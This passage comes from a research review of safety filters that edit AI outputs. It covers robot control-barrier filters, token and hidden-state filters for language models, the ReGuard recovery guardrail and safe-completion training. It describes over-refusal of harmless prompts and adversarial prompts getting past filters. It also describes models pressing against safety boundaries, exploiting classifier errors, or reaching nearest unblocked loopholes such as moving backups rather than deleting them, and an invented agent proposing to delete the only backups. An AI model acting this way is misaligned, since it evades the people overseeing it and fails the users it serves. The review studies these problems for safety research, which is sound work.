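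Without the term that discourages blocking, the cart-pole filter was still safe, but the return was lower. The filter must have lost performance by accepting too few of the policy's actions, not through the choice of distance, because the cart-pole has only one control and every weighted distance gives the same closest action.

A single flat boundary limits which actions the filter can accept. If a robot could safely pass an obstacle on either side but not drive straight ahead, the filter would also have to block one of the safe sides.

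### Recognising a bad action and choosing a better one

All these methods assume that the filter can identify which actions are safe in the current state. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how well learned models can do this. The policies were vision-language-action models that controlled a simulated robot arm, and violations included pushing the wrong object by more than 5 mm. At each decision, the filter checked the policy's chosen sequence of movements. If it predicted a violation, it compared 15 other sequences sampled from the same policy and executed the one with the fewest predicted violations. Sampling the alternatives from the policy is another way to stay close to its intent without measuring distance.

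When the filter used an exact copy of the simulator for its predictions, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks. Bolla then tested whether learned safety critics could replace the simulator, using AUROC, the chance that a critic gives a random unsafe case a higher danger score than a random safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

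Across all situations, the critics scored up to 0.864. But a critic that saw only the situation and not the candidate action scored the same, so the critics had mostly learned to recognise dangerous situations. When ranking the 16 candidates within one situation, the critics that saw the candidates scored only 0.551 to 0.560. The best one picked a safe replacement 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice.

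This matters for any filter that executes the closest action a learned score accepts. If the score can't separate safe from unsafe actions in the same state, a better distance only changes which doubtful action the filter executes. The critics might improve with better data, since only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe candidates, and all of them came from one policy.

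Bolla's results also give some support to small edits. In 171 decisions, none of the 64 candidate actions sampled from the policy was safe. Sampling 64 more produced a safe action in 6.4% of these decisions, while small, structured changes to the original proposal did so in 76.6%. A safe action was often close to the original proposal, but the policy rarely proposed it. But the small edits did not make full episodes safer than two simple fallback motions that lifted the arm, at least in a test where 93% of episodes were already safe.

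A filter that tried only the fallback motions, without comparing the policy's other candidates, came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety on one benchmark and 3.5 points on another. On the second benchmark, it lowered task success by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full filter. Bolla concludes that ranking the policy's other candidates adds little once the filter has fallbacks, but ran this comparison with only one policy.

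### What drivers felt

In their racing study, Oh and colleagues could ask the drivers what they intended, which is impossible with the policies in these experiments. Each participant drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of the two filters or none, then another five minutes without help. They knew they might get assistance in the middle session, but not whether they had it or what kind it was.

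After each session, the drivers rated statements about the drive, including one that came close to measuring whether the edits matched their intent: "There were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted". Drivers with the closest-action filter reported more control and a smoother drive than those with the override, and more satisfaction than either of the other groups. Drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, but the differences from the closest-action group were not statistically significant.

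The filter used unweighted Euclidean distance, with steering, throttle and brake each scaled from −1 to 1. A change of a tenth of the range therefore counted the same for all three, even though a driver might mind a change in steering more than an equal change in braking. The study supports small edits over an override that ignores the driver, but because no group drove with a different weighting, it does not show that Euclidean distance is the best way to measure the size of an edit.

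The closest-action filter also began to intervene earlier, which may explain part of the result. Oh and colleagues varied this timing in a separate test with an automated driver. Earlier intervention made the car's motion smoother but increased the average size of the edits. They chose an intermediate setting, partly by trying it themselves. A distance that counts only the size of the edits would therefore miss what drivers gain from smoothness.

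In the final session, after the filter was removed, average lap times got worse in both groups that had driven with a filter, while the group that had never had one kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that drivers had come to depend on the corrections. Still, a filter can satisfy drivers by closely matching what they want and still leave them with less practice at avoiding the mistakes it corrects.

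## Editing the outputs of language models and their agents

A car's steering, throttle and brake commands are numbers, so even a crude measure of distance can identify the smallest correction. It is harder to say what counts as a small correction to a text. In many of the systems that Du and Chan survey, a language model only sets numbers for a faster controller, such as target values or gains, so the geometry of the earlier filters still applies. That geometry does not apply directly when the model answers a user or sends a command to a software tool.

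### Text as a state and tokens as actions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the system draws one and adds it to the text. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) treats this process as a control problem. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A classifier's score serves as the function h, which is positive for acceptable text and negative for unacceptable text, so the boundary is where the score is zero.

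Their filter accepts a token t after the text x only if

h(x + t) ≥ (1 − α) h(x),

where x + t is the text with the token added and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the filter blocks only tokens that would make the score negative. At α = 0.3, the score may lose at most 30% of its value per token, so a text that scores 0.5 can drop to 0.35 but not straight to 0.1. The filter sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

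A robot can back away from a wall, but a token stays in the text unless the system deletes it. Still, almost any text has some acceptable continuation, even if it is only an apology, so a filter can usually keep the output safe, though keeping it useful is harder.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that blocking and rescaling is the smallest possible change to the next-token probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P be the model's probabilities, S the set of accepted tokens, P(S) their total probability, and P_S the rescaled probabilities. For any distribution Q that uses only accepted tokens,

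KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P_S) − ln P(S).

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is zero exactly when Q = P_S. The smallest edit therefore has size −ln P(S), which is 0.11 if the accepted tokens had 90% of the probability and 4.6 if they had 1%.

One could get the same probabilities by drawing a token from the unedited model, keeping it if the filter accepts it, and otherwise drawing again from the accepted tokens. Safe tokens then pass unchanged, as with any minimal-edit filter. But the replacement for a blocked token need not resemble it, because the filter only keeps the probabilities close to the unedited model's.

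### How near the boundary the text stays

In the 2024 experiment, the filter was meant to keep the output of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, positive in tone. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the score h. Miyaoka and Inoue generated 100 continuations of up to 30 tokens for the prompt "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". With α = 1, the score stayed positive, but the filter often selected tokens that left it near zero. With α = 0.3, the scores clustered further inside the safe set. The filter kept the text close to the boundary even though the model was frozen and learned nothing from it, as with the robot and the wall.

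The filter blocked an average of 210 tokens per continuation at α = 1, 138 at α = 0.8 and 162 at α = 0.3. Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that a gentler approach to the boundary reduces interventions. However, these counts don't measure how often the text changed. The filter checks tokens in order of probability until it has found 30 acceptable ones, so it blocks many that the model would probably never have written.

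The 2025 experiment used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit comments as prompts, chosen because the unfiltered model had given them non-positive continuations. Another language model scored the results for naturalness and positivity.

| Filter | Tokens blocked per text | Naturalness | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| α = 1 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| α = 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
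| α = 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| α = 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| α = 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| α = 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

Setting α below 1 did not consistently reduce the number of blocked tokens, since α = 0.6 and α = 0.2 both blocked more than α = 1. Naturalness was lower with every filter than without one, though the differences are small for a sample of 50 texts. At α = 0, where the score may never fall, one text ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely #fun" instead of a complete sentence, even though each edit was the smallest that met the condition.

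### The smallest edit to a token and to a whole answer

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. Only 1% of the continuations of A are safe, while all continuations of B are safe. Neither token is unsafe in itself, and the unsafe continuations of A become recognisable at the second token.

A filter that blocks unsafe tokens as they arise leaves the first step alone, so A keeps its probability of 0.9. At the second step, the filter forces the text into the 1% of continuations that are safe. The alternative is to generate whole answers and keep only the safe ones. The chance that a safe answer starts with A is then

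0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 0.083.

Both methods give only safe answers, but they differ greatly in which safe answers they give. The KL divergence from the original model measures the size of each edit.

| Method | Probability of A | Edit at the first token | Edit to the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block unsafe tokens as they arise | 0.9 | 0 | 4.14 |
| Keep only safe whole answers | 0.083 | 1.84 | 2.22 |

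The token filter makes no edit at first and a very large one later, so its total edit is nearly twice as large as that from keeping only safe whole answers. Keeping only safe whole answers makes the smallest possible total edit, by the same argument as for single tokens, but it requires a large change before anything unsafe has appeared. It also takes more computation, since the system would have to generate about nine answers for each one it keeps. Like the token filter, robot filters that minimise each step's edit separately can make a larger total edit than necessary.

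The smaller total edit is not necessarily closer to what the user wanted. If A begins a direct answer and B begins a refusal, keeping only safe answers raises the refusal rate from 10% to 92%. With the token filter, the model still answers directly in 90% of cases, but its answers are ones that were very unlikely under the original model, so they may be odd or unhelpful.

Looking a few tokens ahead is a compromise that also helps with sentences that start badly and end well, such as Miyaoka and Inoue's example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" They tested a version of their filter that generates several three-token continuations, discards those that fail the CBF condition, and picks one of the rest. With two acceptable candidates to choose from at each step, all of its texts were positive, compared with 70% for a method that takes the better-scoring of two candidates without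 a constraint. The filter's texts also scored higher for naturalness, at 0.722 compared with 0.592.

The filter's output may sound natural partly because of how it selects phrases. It samples candidates from the model in proportion to their probabilities, then weights them by those probabilities again. This favours likely phrases more strongly than the original model does, so the result is not the closest safe distribution, even over three tokens.

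### Correcting the model's hidden states

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the edit inside the model, in its hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Its method, BarrierSteer, trains a small neural network b to be positive on hidden states from safe responses and negative on those from unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including harmless words.

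During generation, the filter looks at how the hidden state z at layer 20 has changed since the previous token. When the change violates the barrier condition, it finds the closest change u that satisfies it:

minimise ‖u − (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇b(zₜ)ᵀu + αb(zₜ) ≥ 0.

The model continues from zₜ₋₁ + u. Finding u is the same projection onto a single linear constraint as for a robot, so a one-line formula solves it. Correcting a token took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for an earlier method that searched for each correction by gradient descent. To handle several kinds of harm, Tran and colleagues merge their barriers into one smooth function. On Qwen2 1.5B, merging barriers for 14 risk categories cut harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for single barriers.

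α works differently here than for the robot at the wall, because the hidden state may already be on the unsafe side when the filter acts. In that case, a higher α forces a faster return to the safe side. At α = 0.01, the value used in the main tests, the change has to make up only about 1% of the shortfall per token.

The next table gives three results without and with the filter: the share of adversarial prompts that led to a harmful response, the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

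| Model | Harmful responses (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Harmful responses became rare for all four models, though prompts optimised against the protected model still succeeded between 2% and 53% of the time. Three of the models kept most of their mathematical ability, but Qwen2's score almost halved. Making the correction ten times weaker (α = 0.001) did not restore the score, which was 13.0%. Three other methods that alter hidden states also scored between 12% and 13% on this model, while a fourth scored 23%. The loss therefore seems to depend little on the strength of the correction, and a small change to a hidden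 state can evidently make an answer much worse.

With a stronger correction (α = 1), Qwen2 refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Tran and colleagues also tried using their classifier only to trigger a fixed push to the hidden state. This reduced harmful responses much less, which supports adapting the correction to the current state. The result is weaker evidence that a small correction preserves the answer, because the share of harmful responses doesn't show what the model wrote instead.

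### Requiring distance from the toxicity threshold

A CBF condition limits how quickly text approaches the boundary but not how close it can get. With α = 0.3, a text's score could still fall from 0.5 to 0.014 in ten tokens. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) object that earlier filters can count text as safe when it is arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, where a small error in the classifier or the model may be enough to take it across.

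Their filter builds on *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025), in which Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada treat the passage of text through the model's layers as motion over time. They add a controllable token in front of the prompt and adjust it from layer to layer. This token influences the last token, from which the model predicts the next word. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, controlling only the added token is enough to keep a smooth toxicity score below its threshold for almost every choice of the model's attention weights. They leave the design of the controller to others.

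Singh and colleagues replace the barrier condition with a stricter one. Here h is the amount by which the toxicity score is below the threshold, ε is a minimum margin and h_c is a larger target distance. Their condition uses a barrier Lyapunov function, such as

V(h) = ln[h / (h − ε)],

which grows without limit as h falls toward ε. The filter requires h to change at a rate of at least

β[V(h) − V(h_c)] / |V′(h)|,

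where β sets the strength. In their test, ε was 0.1, h_c was 0.3 and β was 2. At h = 0.2, the formula requires h to rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time. At h = 0.4, it lets h fall by up to 0.28. An ordinary CBF condition would let h fall in both cases. The filter still makes the smallest correction that satisfies its condition, but satisfying it can take a much larger correction.

They tested this on a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It had one attention head and two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.340 with their filter and 0.080 with the CBF filter. Their filter's average control effort was 56 times as high, at 24.2 compared with 0.43. When a disturbance of size 0.10 acted against the filter, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of runs with their filter and 55% with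 the CBF filter. With a disturbance twice as large, the figures were 65% and 78%.

Even without a disturbance, 1.3% of runs with the new filter violated the required margin. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simulation's time steps caused this, since their proof assumes continuous control. They make no claim about deployed language models. They also did not test the simplest alternative, an ordinary CBF filter with a stricter toxicity threshold, so the results support keeping a margin more than they support this method of keeping it.

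### Four distances between outputs

Each text filter depends on how it measures the closeness of two texts. The simplest measure is the number of characters that change. By this measure, "the payment is now approved" and "the payment is not approved" are one character apart, although they mean opposite things. Two correct translations of a sentence can differ in almost every character.

Embedding distance compares lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to whole texts, usually so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This handles paraphrases much better. It can still miss a small but important difference, such as one wrong digit in an account number, because the texts are otherwise the same. BarrierSteer uses a related distance between hidden states, but it measures a change inside the model before the model produces any text, and that change's effect on the text depends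 on all the later layers.

Measuring an edit by how much it changes token probabilities avoids the need to compare meanings. This distance measures how unusual the edited text is for the model, which is useful for keeping the text fluent, but it doesn't measure the edit's consequences. If a model is equally likely to write "two" or "ten" before "tablets", blocking either word is an edit of the same size, regardless of the effect on the patient.

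The last option is to compare the effects of the outputs. Two differently worded commands that delete the same file then count as identical, and two payments to different accounts are far apart. This comparison is closest to what a user cares about, but it requires predicting the consequences and deciding which of them matter. That decision raises the same problem as the task-weighted distances for robots, because the weights may come from the same objective that produced the unsafe proposal.

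### When the nearest permitted command is useless

In an invented example, an agent has to free 20 GB of disk space so that a database can keep running. It proposes to delete a folder that contains the only backups, and the filter forbids this. The table shows this proposal and three commands that the filter permits. The backup files are already compressed, so compressing them again frees no space.

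| Command | Result | Characters changed | Space freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r /srv/backups` | Deletes the backups (blocked) | 0 | 60 GB |
| `rm -r /srv/backup` | Deletes an old, empty folder | 1 | 0 GB |
| `gzip -r /srv/backups` | Tries to compress the backups | 4 | 0 GB |
| `rm -r /var/cache/pkg` | Deletes installation files that the system can download again | 9 | 25 GB |

The command with the fewest changed characters does nothing useful. Embedding distance might favour compressing the backups, since that is also about saving space, but it would not free any space either. The only command that frees space is the one least similar to the proposal.

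A filter that compared effects would choose to delete the installation files only if it gave more weight to free space than to which files disappear. The filter could infer that priority from the agent's instructions, but it would then be working out how to do the task and not just correcting a command. If the user had asked the agent to remove the backups because they contained private data, deleting installation files would serve no purpose. The best response would then be to ask the user, which a filter can do only if asking is one of the permitted actions.

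A small change to a robot's speed or steering angle usually has a small effect, but a single character can determine whether a command does nothing or deletes everything. The distance from a command to the nearest permitted one therefore gives little indication of how much of the task the edited command will still accomplish.

### Recovery in place of refusal

Many guardrails for language models block the output instead of editing it, so the question of how far to change it doesn't arise. *From Refusal to Recovery* points out that doing nothing can itself cause harm, for example if a model steering a car toward an obstacle stops giving commands. Its guardrail, ReGuard, instead learns a fallback policy that tries to bring the system back to safety. ReGuard defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the wording of the output.

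ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Reinforcement learning trains it to estimate how close the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If a proposed action would lead to failure by this estimate, ReGuard replaces it with its own action, which is not chosen to be as close as possible to the proposal. ReGuard does keep its wording close to an ordinary language model's, by multiplying that model's probability for each token by a factor that grows with the token's estimated safety. This softer form of the KL edit makes dangerous tokens less likely without removing them.

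In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove by itself, compared with 85.2% for a similar policy that knew the car's exact position. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, did so in 39.5% of runs. The same guardrail, which had trained with a 1B model, then corrected the driving of three language models of increasing size and raised their success rates more than any other guardrail did. A guardrail that stopped the car at the first sign of danger had the fewest failures, but no more successes than the unprotected models, because a stopped run never reached the goal.

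Adding a good fallback to the blocking guardrail hardly helped. That guardrail had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a failure at the next step, when it was often too late to recover. A replacement action is therefore useful only if the monitor detects the danger early enough. ReGuard's own monitor rejected only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover.

In one test of the guardrail ReGuard, an agent could remove up to five items from a shopping cart and had to bring the total under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and an unadapted model of the same size as ReGuard succeeded with five. The test counted any total under $50 as a success and did not check whether the items left in the cart were the ones the user needed, so a guardrail could succeed without preserving the user's task.

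ReGuard also gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard intervened only at dangerous moments, the share of successful drives rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. It intervened on 62% of steps. The success rate rose less, from 26.4% to 41.6%, for a driver that listened only to urgent-sounding advice. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action in these tests, so the results measure only how well it phrased corrections.

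For ordinary text, a comparable approach is to go back and rewrite the unsafe part. *RBCBF* notes that such repairs often either worsen the response or allow repeated violations, particularly when the prompt keeps leading the model back to unsafe text. Its method uses the risk accumulated over the text to choose where to intervene, then corrects the token probabilities. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the refusal boundary unchanged but steers refusals toward an explanation and a constructive alternative.

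### Training the model to give the safe answer itself

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way to make the correction during training, based on the safety of the model's answer rather than on whether the request should be refused. The model first learns to reason about written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to the severity of the violation. It also rewards indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

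OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained in this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was considerably more helpful. The two models differed in other ways, but OpenAI also reports improvements in controlled experiments.

Nothing repairs the answer before the reward is calculated, so an unsafe proposal reduces the reward. This removes the main reason a model behind a filter might keep making unsafe proposals, but it does not keep the model away from the boundary. Suppose an answer gains one point for each unit of detail and loses k points for each unit beyond the safe amount. The best answer gives exactly the safe amount of detail if k is more than 1, and goes past it if k is less than 1. The model can get more reward by operating at the boundary, which matches the stated aim of helping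 users "as fully as possible within safety constraints". Uncertainty about where the boundary is would favour stopping earlier, as long as the penalty is large enough.

### Whether a model learns to press against its editor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gave a general reason to expect policies to push toward any boundary. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the argument with an AI whose goal is human happiness. When it plans to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that. It then plans to give them cocaine, and after the programmers penalise a list of drugs, it looks for a new drug. The blocked plan ranked highest because some feature of it served the goal, and similar plans are likely to share that feature.

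The argument applies only when the AI is searching for whatever serves its goal, there are too many similar options for the designers to rule out, and the designers cannot specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition because one can list every square, and chess does not meet the third because its rules define a win exactly.

Yudkowsky's AI finds the similar plan by its own search. A minimal-edit filter can produce the same result even when the model does no search, because the filter picks the closest action the rules allow. If a rule forbids deleting backups, the closest permitted command might move them to a temporary folder that the computer empties when it restarts. An error in the rule therefore does more harm with a minimal-edit filter than with one that chooses a very different safe action.

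In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader named Paul replies that the argument mainly shows that one design is hopeless. He says nobody sensible would build a system that maximises a fixed objective and then patch it with penalties, so the problem need not arise in designs people would actually use. Yudkowsky answers that the alternatives may well search for a maximum too.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is more constructive, proposing that an agent learn a general rule from specific corrections. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and then a blue one after its owner forbids breaking white vases, it should learn not to break vases. One commenter adds that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another points out that this works only when the intended rule is the simpler one.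 If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than whatever they meant to reward.

This is the strongest reply for language models, because they already learn from examples what kinds of answer to avoid. Safe-completion training depends on such generalisation, since no one could list every unsafe answer. How well this generalisation protects against Yudkowsky's problem depends on what the limit measures. A shopping agent that spends $49.99 of a $50 budget is at the boundary but has done nothing wrong, because the budget matches exactly what the user cares about. A toxicity score is only a proxy for harm, so a model that learns to produce answers just under the threshold may have learned more about the classifier's mistakes than about harm.

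Training behind a token filter could also leave a model proposing unsafe tokens, even without any search for loopholes. Suppose the filter blocks a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.99, and the training algorithm treats the rescaled probabilities as the model's own. Those probabilities do not depend on the blocked token's score, so the gradient for that score is zero, much like the blocked gradient in robot filters. The model can keep giving the token a probability of 0.99 indefinitely, unless learning about other tokens happens to change it. If the algorithm instead raises the accepted token's original probability, the blocked token's probability has to fall.

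The experiments on text filters don't show how often either happens. Miyaoka and Inoue, Tran and colleagues, and *From Refusal to Recovery* all left the filtered models unchanged. Their counts of blocked tokens and interventions measure what the models proposed before editing, but those models had never trained with the filter. OpenAI's comparison does involve training, but no editor changed the model's outputs before they were rewarded. To test the claim, researchers would need to train copies of a model with and without the editor and compare what each writes before any edit, as in the test for robots.
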